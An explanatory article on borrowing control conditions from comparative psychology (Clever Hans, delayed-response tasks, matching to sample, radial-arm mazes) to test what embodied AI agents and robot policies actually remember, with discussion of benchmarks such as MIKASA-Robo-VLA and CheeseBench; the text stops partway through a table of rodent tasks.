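# Testing What Embodied AI Agents Remember with Methods from Animal Cognition

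## Why a correct choice does not show what was remembered

Comparative psychology is the study of how different animal species perceive, learn, remember and decide. Animals cannot describe what they remember, so psychologists study what they do. Over more than a century, psychologists have developed many experiments in which the correct choice depends on something the animal saw earlier. AI researchers now use these designs for embodied agents, which are AI systems that perceive and act in a physical or simulated space through a body or a viewpoint. Many of these agents are also long-horizon, meaning their tasks take so many steps that something the agent saw near the start can determine what it should do near the end.

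One of the simplest designs uses two identical cups. An experimenter puts food under one while a dog watches, lowers a screen for ten seconds, raises it and lets the dog go. The dog walks to the correct cup.

A dog that chooses the baited cup may have remembered where the food went. It may also have smelled the food or seen the experimenter glance at the cup. It may always go left, and the food happened to be on the left this time. It may have learned a rule over earlier trials, such as picking the cup that sits slightly askew because someone has just lifted it. Or it may have turned towards the food when it saw it, stood still while the screen was down, and then walked straight ahead. These alternatives to memory are simpler explanations, in that each would produce the same correct choice without the memory the experimenter set out to test.

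Several cognitive processes can generate any one behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not identify the process. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this a many-to-one mapping in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. Collecting more results does not always solve the problem. In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, the cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris discusses two computer models of food-hiding birds that both account for the results of the same 28 experiments. One model replays stored records of past events, while the other only adjusts its preference for a hiding place up or down after each success or failure.

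### Closing off the other routes

The standard remedy is a control condition, a version of the test in which memory and the simpler explanation predict different results. The controls for the two cups are roughly as follows.

| What might produce the choice | Control condition | What the dog does if memory plays no part |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | Rub food on both cups, or secretly take the food away | Chooses at random |
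| The experimenter's glance | Someone who did not see the hiding runs the choice | Chooses at random |
| A side preference | Put food left and right equally often, in an unpredictable order | Scores half, with every error on the same side |
| A rule about how the cups look | Bring new cups, and lift both every time | Falls to chance until it finds a new rule |
| Standing and facing the cup | Lead the dog in a circle behind the screen | Walks wherever it happens to be facing |

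Clever Hans, a horse who performed in Germany in the early 1900s, taught psychologists to worry about the experimenter's glance. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so that fatigue could not explain the failures. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew it, and in 8% of the 49 where the questioner did not. When he wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in two of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners unknowingly bent forward very slightly after posing a problem, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the count was reached, which stopped it.

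An earlier test with smaller blinders had nearly hidden Hans's reliance on sight. Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. His owner counted them as trials without sight, which made Hans appear to do fairly well when he couldn't see. A control that only partly works can be worse than none because it supports the wrong conclusion.

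Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that he was still reviewing papers in which one person sets up the choice, watches the animal make it and records the result. He is not satisfied by an assurance that the experimenter looked straight ahead, since Hans's questioners would have said the same in good faith. He wants blind testing, in which one person sets up the choice and another, who does not know which response is correct, watches the animal. The older alternative is an apparatus that hides the experimenter.

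Running a test in software removes the experimenter whose glances might give away the answer, but it can introduce other cues. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained very simple statistical classifiers on surface features of test questions for language models, mostly counts of words and word pairs. These classifiers cannot reason, yet on several of the nineteen benchmarks they could predict the correct answers well above chance. The researchers found suggestive evidence that language models themselves exploit these patterns, but acknowledged that it was inconclusive. A simulated two-cup task could just as easily allow such a shortcut if the program happened to draw the baited cup one pixel higher.

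Putting the food on each side equally often is called counterbalancing, and it ensures that a fixed habit gives no advantage. Secretly removing the food creates a probe trial, an unrewarded or altered trial placed among ordinary ones to show what the subject was relying on. Voudouris describes a well-known experiment in which scrub jays hid peanuts and kibble in different places, then ate their fill of one. The jays searched where they had hidden the other food even when the experimenters had already removed it, so the sight or smell of the food could not have drawn them there.

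Testing an agent with new cups and in new rooms shows whether its performance transfers, since a rule tied to the old materials should fail on new ones. Transfer is good evidence that the agent isn't using such a rule, but much weaker evidence of what it uses instead. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that a pigeon may transfer a matching task to new material about as well as a monkey does while using a different process, though it also argues that there is almost no evidence of a real difference.

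Another control, for interpreting failures, repeats the test with the same cups and the same walk but leaves the food in plain view. A dog that fails this version has some problem other than memory, so its errors with the screen down don't show whether it remembered. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In 80 of them the robot must carry forward or keep track of information, and in the other ten, called reactive controls, the relevant cue stays visible.

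### Is the simplest process the likeliest?

Controls are usually incomplete. If they leave both memory and smell as possible explanations, many psychologists would apply a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. Morgan's canon forbids explaining an action by a "higher psychical faculty" when one lower on the psychological scale would do. Morgan had seen his own dog lift a gate latch with its head by accident and gradually make a habit of it. Someone who saw only the finished habit might have thought the dog understood latches.

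Morgan's canon is a sound warning against crediting subjects with too much ability, but it has a serious problem as a way of choosing between explanations, as the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argues in *Against Morgan's Canon*. If the data do not separate two explanations, researchers should suspend judgement. Choosing the lower one by default means accepting it without evidence, and guarantees that researchers will sometimes deny abilities that animals have.

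It is also not obvious which explanation is simpler. Voudouris lists nine definitions of cognitive simplicity that comparative psychologists use, and they conflict. A process can count as simple because many species share it, because it evolved long ago, or because it needs little prior experience. Habit learning is common across the animal kingdom, so by the first definition habit is the simpler explanation for a dog picking the askew cup. But the dog could only have learned that habit from earlier trials in which askew cups held food. If this is its first trial, explaining its choice by memory requires fewer assumptions. Morgan himself wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

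According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS), the canon can be defended more modestly as a local tool. Where researchers already know that a species learns by association, they should rule out that explanation before claiming anything more sophisticated. Fitzpatrick would keep the habit of looking for alternative explanations but drop the bias towards lower ones. Under his replacement, Evidentialism, researchers endorse an explanation only when the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether those are higher or lower. Voudouris adds that simplicity still helps researchers think of rival explanations.

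This looks like the better rule for AI agents. Several of the nine definitions rest on evolutionary history, which a neural network does not have. Researchers can also list exactly what information reached an agent at the moment it chose, which they can seldom do for a dog.

### Reading the errors

Taylor and colleagues use the term "success testing" for experiments that score how often the subject succeeds. They contrast it with "signature testing", in which researchers look for the errors, biases and other patterns that a particular process would produce.

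In a hypothetical test, two dogs each choose correctly on 15 of 20 trials. For each dog, the food is on the left in ten trials and on the right in ten, and half the delays on each side are short and half are long. The first dog chooses correctly on all ten left trials but only five of the right trials, which suggests a bias to the left. The second chooses correctly after every short delay but only half of the long ones, which suggests that it relies on something that fades. A dog that could smell the food should do about as well after long delays as after short ones.

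New Caledonian crows will drop stones into a tube to collapse a platform and release food. Judged by success alone, this might be called insight. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* reports that crows that did this spontaneously ignored how heavy the objects were, which would be odd if they understood why dropping works. Three explanations remain: the crow may be poking at the platform with a tool that turns out to be too short and letting go, it may have learned that contact with the platform brings food, or it may understand that contact makes the platform fall. Signature testing narrowed the explanations here without settling on one, and that is probably the most one should expect from it.

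### When a task needs memory at all

Researchers who build agents can first ask whether anything without a memory could pass the test. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, the dog's situation once the screen rises is called partial observability, meaning that the current observation does not contain everything the right action depends on. A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action. Some policies use the whole history of observations and actions, while a memoryless policy uses only the current observation. Under partial observability a memoryless policy can be arbitrarily bad, a 1994 result that *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes as its starting point. It can also be optimal, if the current observation happens to reveal the right action. So a task tests memory only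 if the best policy using the whole history earns more reward than the best memoryless policy.

In the two-cup task, the food is equally likely to go left or right, and a correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. When the screen rises, the scene looks the same on every trial, so a memoryless policy must pick left with some fixed probability p. It is right with probability p when the food is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right, so its average reward is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. A policy with access to the history picks the cup that was filled and earns 1. Memory therefore raises the average reward by 1/2 in this task.

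Leaks shrink the gap between what an agent can score with and without memory. If the experimenter baits the left cup on 70% of trials, an agent that always goes left scores 70%, so memory can add only 30 percentage points. If the two sides are equally likely but a smell gives the answer away on 60% of trials, a memoryless agent can follow the smell on those trials and guess on the rest, scoring 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%. A score of 78% on that version is therefore not evidence of memory.

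If the agent can turn its body and observe its own heading, a memoryless policy can face the food when it is in view, hold still while the screen is down, and go to the cup straight ahead when only cups are in view. This earns 1, and the gap disappears, although nothing inside the agent has carried the location across the delay. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, turned this trick into a method by giving an agent a few bits that it could set and later read back as part of its observation. They argued that with enough such bits a memoryless policy can behave optimally. Whether facing the cup counts as remembering is partly a matter of definition, but the method fails as soon as someone picks the robot up or calls it away, which is a good reason to turn the agent round during the delay.

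Nobody can calculate the best policy for a realistic task, so researchers instead train a no-history baseline, an agent that receives only the current observation. Its score shows how much of the test needs no memory. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) add an upper reference point, the score of an agent that receives what a perfect memory would supply. In their version of the game Battleship, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit, while another sees a grid of all its past hits and misses. They call a task memory-improvable when this kind of extra information raises the score and everything else stays roughly equal.

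That last condition is important. In simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that networks with a memory often beat memoryless networks that could see all of the body's measurements, even though some were hidden from the networks with a memory. Filling in the missing measurements cannot explain this advantage, because the memoryless networks already had them. The networks with a memory were evidently better, or easier to train, for some other reason.

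The choice of chance level matters too. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a no-history baseline from π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In seven of their tasks the robot had to pick one item from several candidates, and the baseline succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts, or 24%. A competent arm that guessed which item to pick would be expected to succeed 35.3 times, so the baseline shows no clear sign of having used the cue. Its success rate looks high when compared with random arm movements, which succeeded once in 4,500 attempts across the whole benchmark. The comparison with guessing is still somewhat imprecise because it assumes that the guessing arm never fumbles. A robot that used the cue slightly and occasionally dropped things could get the same score.

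### Where an agent can keep the past

What counts as "no history" depends on how the agent stores things, and three kinds of agent will come up repeatedly.

Agents trained by reward usually learn what to remember. Tao and colleagues test two common designs. A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step and updates it with each observation. A transformer uses a window of past inputs.

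A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading reports of its situation and issuing commands. Its main memory is the context window, the limited amount of text or images it can consider at one time. Developers often add files of notes that the model can search. When the record grows too long, they may use compaction, which replaces it with a summary that the agent continues from. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) cautions that such memory scaffolding, along with tools and system instructions, can substantially change an artificial agent's apparent psychology. A test therefore measures the model and its scaffolding together. Instructions can also give the task away, so *CheeseBench* (2026) puts language models through laboratory protocols for rodents with reward as the only feedback.

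Robots that run on vision-language-action models often have access to very little of their past. In the main configurations that Cherepanov and colleagues surveyed, OpenVLA takes a single image as input, Octo two, RT-1 six and RoboVLMs sixteen. Their benchmark provides ten observations per second, so sixteen images cover 1.6 seconds. Newer designs add separate memory stores. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines a running summary of task progress with retrieval of earlier visual evidence. The contents of the store also matter. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot with a record of only its own body's past positions coped when it had to recall its own state but struggled to recall which drawer held an object.

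So a ten-second screen is a different test for each agent. The robot with sixteen images loses sight of the hiding after 1.6 seconds and needs another form of memory to succeed. A language-model agent may still have a record in its context window that the food went under the left cup, and needs only to look it up. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) compares the distance between cue and choice with the length of the agent's context. A task tests long-term memory only if the cue falls outside that context; otherwise it tests only short-term memory. For robot tasks, Cherepanov and colleagues measure the information gap, the time between a cue's disappearance and the start of the phase that requires it. The timing of the task fixes this gap in 70 of their 90 tasks, and the gap is longer than sixteen observations in 28 of those 70.

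As a further control, an experimenter can do something with a machine that is impossible with a dog, and erase one memory store (the notes, the transcript or the recurrent state) before replaying exactly the same trial. If accuracy falls to chance, the information was in that store.

### Two ways of being wrong

Nearly all these controls guard against crediting a subject with too much. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that AI research needs equal protection against crediting a subject with too little. Their examples of over-attribution include Hans and image classifiers that rival people at naming objects but fail when someone alters the picture in ways no person would notice. Their examples of under-attribution include the early conclusion that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, which came from a test in which a moving container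 distracted the dogs. For AI, they cite language models' mistakes in arithmetic with large numbers. These mistakes occur partly because the models receive text in chunks, so "100" may be a single symbol, and performance improves greatly when researchers reduce this problem.

Designing a test to avoid one of these mistakes can make the other more likely. Leading the dog in a circle prevents it from using its posture as a cue, but can also distract a dog with an excellent memory. Strange cups may frighten it. A robot can remember the right cup but knock it over, and Cherepanov and colleagues accept that a failure on their long tasks could come from poor memory, clumsy movement or a situation the robot never encountered in training.

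Even Pfungst's careful work contains an example. To test Hans's memory, someone told the horse a number or a day of the week while the questioner was away, and the questioner then returned and asked for it. Hans got two of ten right, and Pfungst concluded that he was incapable of the feats of memory that people claimed. That conclusion is fair as a judgment of those claims. But Pfungst had already shown that Hans could not count, so Hans had no way of tapping out a number even if he remembered hearing it.

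## Holding a cue across a delay

The two-cup test with a ten-second screen is a delayed-response task. A cue shows the subject where to go, the cue disappears, and the subject has to wait before it can move. The American psychologist Walter Hunter ran some of the earliest of these tasks, described in *The delayed reaction in animals and children* (1913). He trained animals to enter whichever of three boxes was lit. He then held the animal in a glass chamber equally far from all three, lit one box, turned the light off, waited, and opened the door. The correct choice was the box that had been lit. He lengthened the wait until the animal could no longer choose it reliably.

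The longest successful waits were 10 seconds for rats, 25 seconds for raccoons, 5 minutes for dogs and 25 minutes for children. The rats and dogs succeeded only when they kept their bodies pointed at the correct box throughout the wait. A rat that turned away for a moment might enter any of the three boxes. The children and some raccoons chose correctly even after turning away, so the raccoons' 25 seconds are better evidence of memory than the dogs' 5 minutes. This evidence is imperfect because a lamp warms its box and may strengthen its smell, and Hunter did not fully control for either.

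The obvious control is to disrupt the animal's posture during the delay. Harlow (1932) did this by distracting and disorienting primates, and concluded that they were not relying on the direction their bodies faced. He also gave them two delayed problems at once. Some Old World monkeys solved these, which would be hard to do just by facing the right answer. *Comparative behavior of primates*, a survey of 24 zoo animals with delays from zero to over three minutes, reports that ability rose from lemurs to apes. The evidence for that ranking is weak because the survey included only one lemur and two apes, and individuals differed widely.

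In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh tested what monkeys remembered about the food itself. He hid banana under one of two cups while a monkey watched, then secretly swapped it for lettuce. Monkeys that had seen banana go under the cup lifted it, searched around it and often left the lettuce, whereas monkeys that had seen lettuce go under usually ate it. Posture could explain why the monkeys chose the right cup, but not why they searched after finding lettuce.

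### Matching to sample

In delayed matching to sample, the cue shows the animal which stimulus to choose, but not where it will appear. A pigeon faces a row of three small discs, called keys, that it can peck. The middle key lights up red, the bird pecks it, and the light goes out. After a delay, the two side keys light up, one red and one green, and the bird gets food for pecking the red one. In delayed non-matching, it must peck the green one instead. The colors switch sides unpredictably, so the bird cannot prepare by leaning left or right during the delay.

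Accuracy falls as the delay grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. White and Brown, in *Forgetting from Short-Term Memory in Delayed Matching to Sample*, describe the decline with an exponential in the square root of time:

d(t) = a · e^(−b√t)

Here d is discriminability, a measure of how well the choices track the sample, t is the delay, a is the value of d with no delay, and b sets how steeply performance falls. If d is the base-10 logarithm of the odds of a correct choice, a is 2, and b is 0.5 with time in seconds, the bird is right 99% of the time with no delay, 94% after one second, 84% after four, 74% after nine and 65% after sixteen. From each of these delays to the next, d falls by the same fraction, about 39%, but the falls take one, three, five and seven seconds.

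Interpreting a poor score requires separating a from b, which can't be done with only one delay. A bird with a low a struggles even with no delay, perhaps because it confuses the colours or never learned the rule, whereas a bird with a high b understands the task but forgets the cue.

Forgetting also continues after the delay ends. *Effects of sample duration, retention interval, and passage of time* (1985) used a version of the task in which a single test stimulus appears and the pigeon pecks or holds back. The four birds did better after longer samples and worse after longer delays, and also got worse as time passed within the test period.

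### What else could get the bird to the right key

A pigeon that has just seen red might remember the colour or the choice it is about to make, and only the first is memory of the cue. An experimenter can separate the two by pairing similar colours with dissimilar choices, so that red means "peck the vertical line" and orange means "peck the horizontal line". If the bird remembers the colour, it should confuse red and orange more often as the delay grows, because they look alike. If it remembers the coming choice, it should increasingly confuse cues whose correct choices look alike.

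Familiarity is another shortcut. If every trial uses new pictures, the bird can peck whichever one looks familiar without remembering when or where it saw it. Reusing a few colours prevents this, since the bird has seen all of them hundreds of times, but reuse also introduces interference. A bird that saw green on the last trial and red on this one may peck green because it has mixed up the two trials, even though it remembers both colours.

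Researchers can check for interference by counting how often a wrong choice would have been right on the previous trial. They can also vary the time between trials separately from the delay, as Nelson (1978) did in *Temporal factors influencing the pigeon's successive matching-to-sample performance*. If they use new pictures, they can keep the agent from relying on familiarity alone by showing both pictures beforehand and making the correct answer depend on which came last.

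### An agent that kept time with its gaze

Software agents can also learn to store an answer in their own behaviour, even when nobody intended them to. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) adapted a task from experiments on humans and monkeys. The agent controls its gaze on a simulated screen. It looks at a central cross, a target appears elsewhere, and a red signal flashes. A yellow signal flashes 0.17 to 1.67 seconds later. The agent must then wait as long as the gap between the two signals before looking at the target, so it has to remember a duration.

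One agent, which had a recurrent network, learned to reproduce durations almost perfectly, including ones it had not trained on. Another had a feedforward network, which turns each image into an action and carries no memory to the next step. This agent learned more slowly, was less precise and coped less well with new durations, but it still reproduced the trained durations surprisingly well.

The recorded gaze paths show how each agent timed the interval. The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the centre until the yellow signal, then moved it steadily to the target. Its internal activity rose between the two signals and fell back afterwards. The feedforward agent started moving its gaze along a fixed path as soon as the red signal flashed. When the yellow signal came, it switched to another path that ended at the target. After a longer interval, its gaze was further along the first path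 and took longer to reach the target. Its view depended on where it was looking, so the current image always indicated how much time had passed.

Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the biologists' term for coordination through changes to the surroundings. They compare it with an experiment in which rats developed stereotyped movements that filled an interval they had to time. Autostigmergy is also a form of the external memory that lets a memoryless policy behave optimally, except that this agent was not given any bits to write to.

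The errors show how signature testing can mislead. The feedforward agent, which had no internal memory, overshot the shortest durations and undershot the longest, and its responses became more variable as the durations grew. People and monkeys make similar errors, and a model built for them roughly fitted the agent's responses. The agent with a memory was nearly perfect. Anyone who inferred a shared mechanism from the error pattern would have wrongly concluded that the feedforward agent, rather than the one with a memory, had an internal clock.

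A simple control would be to hold the agent's gaze still between the two signals. This should barely affect the recurrent agent, which keeps its gaze nearly still anyway, but it would prevent the feedforward agent from using its gaze movements to track time.

### Ninety tasks for a robot arm

*MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, a benchmark by Cherepanov and colleagues, brings many of these designs together for simulated robot arms. It has 90 tasks, three times as many as the next largest suite they compare it with. It extends the 32-task suite in *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) and increases the number of memory types from four to ten.

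| Memory type | Tasks | What the robot has to do in a typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 18 | Touch the cube whose colour matches one it saw earlier |
| Spatial | 14 | Return a cube to where it started (ten of the 14 are reactive controls) |
| Capacity | 12 | Touch every colour from an earlier display, in any order |
| Temporal | 12 | Press a button as many times as a lamp blinked |
| Negative | 9 | Touch the one colour missing from an earlier display |
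| Sequential | 6 | Touch several colours in the order they appeared |
| Procedural | 6 | Trace the shape that another cube traced |
| Prospective | 5 | Finish gathering cubes, then press the button matching a lamp that flashed meanwhile |
| Tracking | 4 | Find the right cup after the cups have moved |
| Checklist | 4 | Test batteries one by one and report which work |

The object tasks are delayed matching tasks, and the negative tasks are close to non-matching. If the robot's memory starts empty in each episode, earlier trials cannot interfere. But the robot can then solve the simplest object tasks by familiarity alone, because the right colour is the only one it saw before the choice. In some stricter negative tasks, the robot must find a new combination of shape and colour, and recognising either one alone may not help.

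Time limits range from 25 to 2,160 steps (2.5 seconds to 3.6 minutes), but an episode's length is a poor measure of how long the robot must remember, because the robot spends much of the episode watching, waiting and moving its arm. In the longest blink-counting task, a typical demonstration takes 788 steps, yet the information gap is zero because the robot may start pressing as soon as the blinking stops. Demonstrations of the long five-colour matching task are shorter, typically 390 steps, but the gap is usually around 250.

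The gap is only the minimum time the robot must remember. The blink-counting robot must also remember the total while it presses, just as the pigeons in 1985 kept forgetting during the test. Fifteen tasks have a gap of zero, and another ten have no fixed gap because the wait depends on how fast the robot works. Six of the 28 tasks whose gap exceeds sixteen observations are timing tasks, in which the robot must act after a stated number of steps. These have no hidden cue to recall, and an arm could in principle keep time by moving, as the feedforward agent did with its gaze.

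### Reading the baseline's 21%

The no-history baseline succeeded in 21.1% of its attempts on 14 of the tasks, but its failures cannot all be attributed to having no memory. It also failed often on the two reactive controls, in which a rolling ball stayed in view. It deflected the ball to its goal in 40% of attempts and caught it in only 5%. Its best score, 50%, came on a memory task that required returning a cube to its starting place.

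The rolling-ball controls also involve some memory, because one still image shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. The 2025 suite counted tasks of the same name as memory tasks because the robot had to estimate the ball's speed from several positions. A motionless cue would make a better control because there would be no speed to estimate.

Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the baseline only once, tested it 20 times per task and covered only seven of the ten memory types. The baseline succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts on the three longest tasks and in 58 of 220 on the other 11. But only those three required the robot to remember a set of colours, an ordered list or a series of shapes, so the difference could come from how much it had to remember rather than for how long. The baseline also carried out eight actions at a time without a new observation, which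 may hurt it more on long tasks.

Acting in those batches can also substitute for memory. In a separate experiment, two trained copies of π0.5, neither with a memory, had to push whichever of several cups covered a ball. They succeeded in 93% and 95% of attempts when they acted in batches of eight, but in 28% and 33% when they looked again after every action. The most likely explanation is that the arm committed to a movement while the ball was still visible and continued after the cup covered it. Standing still served the same purpose for Hunter's dogs. In the five-colour matching task, where nothing shows which way to reach until the cubes reappear, neither way of acting succeeded in more than 28% of attempts, compared with 20% for guessing.

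The same contrast appears when a different robot model is given a recurrent memory. Its success rose from 4% to 94% on five-colour matching, but only from 83% to 96% on the cups. It is hard to tell exactly how much of the gain came from memory, because the version with memory also looked again after every action, while the version without it worked in batches. But batching alone had little effect on colour matching in the π0.5 experiment, so most of the 90-point gain probably comes from memory.

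How long a robot can remember may also depend on its training. In one trial, the robot had to remember the colour for 37 to 40 steps. A robot whose training linked events up to 64 steps apart chose correctly in 54% of attempts, while one whose training was limited to 16 steps did so in 8%. Both training runs stopped early and at different points, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The software also has a Clever Hans problem. In six tasks meant to hide the cue, a diagnostic channel keeps giving the answer to any robot that reads everything the simulator provides. The baseline never received that channel, but Cherepanov and colleagues advise discarding any result from those tasks where the robot did, since this can't be detected from the score.

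An animal researcher would still want a proper forgetting curve. Most of the delay tasks have at most two versions, one short and one long, and a curve with two free parameters can fit any two points. But in the long colour tasks, each episode has a random delay of 50 to 450 steps, so researchers could sort the attempts by delay and plot success against it.

They would also want to vary delay and load independently. Some families combine three set sizes with short and long delays, but a robot with seven colours to touch must remember the last one while it touches the other six. A typical demonstration takes 342 steps with seven ordered colours and 165 with three, so the larger set also means a longer delay. Showing seven colours and then asking about only one would separate the effect of load from that of delay.

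The remaining check is whether the robot stores the cue in its arm's posture. For the long tasks, the baseline's evaluation held the arm still while the cue was visible, but the released evaluation code does not do this by default. Holding the arm still may not be enough if the robot can see its last sixteen images. Just after the cube disappears, the robot could move its arm slightly to one side for red or to the other for blue, then infer the colour from the arm's position long after the images of the cube are gone. Moving the arm to a random position just before the choice would remove that record, and comparing success with and without the move would show how much the robot had relied on it.

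## Remembering one's own earlier choices in a maze

In a delayed-response task, the experimenter decides what the animal has to remember, whereas an animal searching for food has to remember its own choices. It has to keep track of which places it has already emptied, and that list grows with every choice. The usual test of this memory is the radial-arm maze, which the psychologists Olton and Samuelson introduced in *Remembrance of places passed* (1976).

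Olton and Samuelson tested rats in a maze with eight arms, each about four feet long, extending from a central platform like the spokes of a wheel. At the end of each arm was a cup of food that the rat could not see from the centre. The experimenter didn't refill the cups during a trial, so going back into an arm was an error, and a rat that made no errors would enter eight different arms in its first eight choices. The rats averaged more than seven different arms in those eight choices.

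A rat choosing at random would miss any given arm eight times running with probability (7/8)^8, or about 34%. The number of different arms it should enter in eight choices is therefore

8 × (1 − (7/8)^8) ≈ 5.25

If it chooses at random but never goes straight back into the arm it has just left, the figure rises to 5.6. The rats did much better than either figure. But a rat that always turns into the next arm clockwise gets a perfect eight, and it only needs to know which arm it has just left. So beating chance in this maze isn't enough to show memory.

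### Scent trails and turning habits

A rat might also smell which cups still hold food, or leave a scent in each arm and avoid arms that smell of itself. Experimenters can test this by covering the maze in a stronger odour. A neater test is to rotate the maze mid-trial, so that an arm the rat has already emptied points to a part of the room it has not visited. Any scent moves with the arm, while the lamp, the sink and the experimenter's chair stay put. Swapping two arms works in the same way. Best and Thompson (1989) recount that when Olton and Samuelson rotated the maze, the rats avoided the places they had been in the room, not the arms they had walked along.

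Zoladek and Roberts (1978) tested the senses separately, for instance by playing white noise on alternate trials to mask sounds. Sight was critical, but smell and hearing were not. Rats without visual cues showed some signs of relying on the feel of their own movements, which could mean either that they were keeping track of their position or that they were just following a turning routine.

Turning routines are a realistic worry because rats often turn the same way after each choice and enter a nearby arm, as Cook, Brown and Riley (1985) note in *Flexible Memory Processing by Rats*. Some of their rats had such habits, although those with stronger habits were no more accurate. Shutting the rat in the centre between choices disrupts a routine, but the rat may be able to resume it when the doors open. A better control is to choose the first arms for the rat. In one experiment with a 12-arm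 maze, Cook and colleagues did this by opening one door at a time in random order. They then closed all the doors for five seconds, opened them all and let the rat finish.

After six forced visits, the rats re-entered 0.8% of the emptied arms before they found the last of the food, whereas a rat that circled round from its last arm would have re-entered about 70%. This difference is hard to explain unless the rats had some record of where they had been.

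Rats can remember their earlier choices for days. *Rats show up to 72 h of significant retention for spatial memory* (2024) reports above-chance choices three days after the rats' first visits. A separate check found that the rats could not identify the arms with food by smell. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Where have I been*, the schedule may explain why this study succeeded where earlier ones had not. The researchers raised the delay in stages from one hour to 72, and kept the gap between trials longer than the delay within them. If both intervals were 24 hours, a rat that remembered yesterday's visits may not know whether they belonged to the current trial.

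None of these controls rules out a simpler explanation, habituation, which is the tendency of animals to lose interest in things they have recently encountered. *The role of habituation in hippocampus-dependent spatial working memory tasks* considers whether this is why they avoid visited arms. If so, the rat does keep a trace of where it has been, but the trace is closer to a loss of interest in that place than to a memory of eating the food there. This resembles the familiarity problem in matching tasks that use new pictures on every trial.

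### Looking back or looking ahead

A rat partway through the maze could keep a list of the arms it has visited or of those it still has to visit. Either list is enough to finish without errors. Cook and colleagues realised that the first list grows as the second shrinks, which might reveal which one a rat was using. They took rats out of the 12-arm maze after two, four, six, eight or ten choices, waited 15 minutes and put them back.

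| Choices before the delay | Arms to remember, looking back | Arms to remember, looking ahead | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

If a delay hurts performance more when there is more to remember, a rat that remembers only the places it has visited should do worst after a late delay, and one that remembers only the places it has yet to visit should do worst after an early delay. A rat that uses whichever list is shorter should do worst when the delay comes in the middle.

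A rat that leaves the maze after two choices still has ten arms to find when it returns, so it has many more chances to make a mistake than one that leaves after ten. Even without a delay, the rats eventually re-entered 22% of their first two arms but only 5% of their first ten. To isolate the delay's effect, Cook and colleagues took the share of earlier arms that a rat re-entered after the delay and subtracted the corresponding share for trials without a delay.

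The delay caused the most errors when it came midway through the maze. The kinds of errors also fit the idea of a switch. After an early or midway delay, the rats' errors were mostly returns to the arms they had visited longest ago, as expected if a remembered list of past visits were fading. After a late delay, the order of the earlier visits had little or no effect on which arms they re-entered.

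Another plausible explanation is that rats remember only the arms they have visited, but choose more carefully when little food is left. To test this, Cook and colleagues offered rats a choice between just two open arms after the delay, one visited and one not. A guess is then right half the time however far through the maze the rat is, so extra caution should not help. In the first half of the experiment, the rats still made the most errors when the delay came in the middle of a trial. They made too few errors in the second half to show any pattern.

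The switch does not always appear. After a 60-minute delay, even rats with only two arms left tended to re-enter the arms they had visited first, so at least some of them seem to have reverted to remembering the arms they had visited. *Radial Maze Analog for Pigeons* (2008) found no switch when pigeons faced a similar problem, and a delay hurt their performance about equally whenever it came. That study attributes earlier evidence of switching to the subtraction and to animals choosing arms in a regular order. This criticism applies less to the two-arm experiment, which needed no subtraction and forced the early choices in random order. Those rats had also had about 85 earlier trials in the maze, and a rat can hardly remember which arms are still to come until it knows the maze well. Highly trained rats probably do switch when the delay is about 15 minutes. Where switching occurs, it is evidence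 against habituation as the whole explanation, because fading habituation would not explain why a late delay does less harm than one in the middle.

### Nine rodent experiments as text

A language-model agent can write either list down. *CheeseBench*, by Zacharie Bugaud, recreates the radial maze and eight other rodent experiments as small worlds drawn with keyboard characters. The agent sees walls, open floor and an arrow that marks its own position and heading. It can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put, and it sends up to eight of these actions at a time. With each reply it can write itself a note of up to 500 characters. In the default setting it sees its last five observations and the actions that followed them, so anything older has to go in the note. For every task, the agent gets the same instruction to maximise reward and the same general advice, but it isn't told what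 the goal is.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a hidden platform | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one real escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Take the correct route to the goal arm | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the correct one of two arms | 80% |
| Radial-arm maze | Empty the four arms with food, out of eight | 70% |
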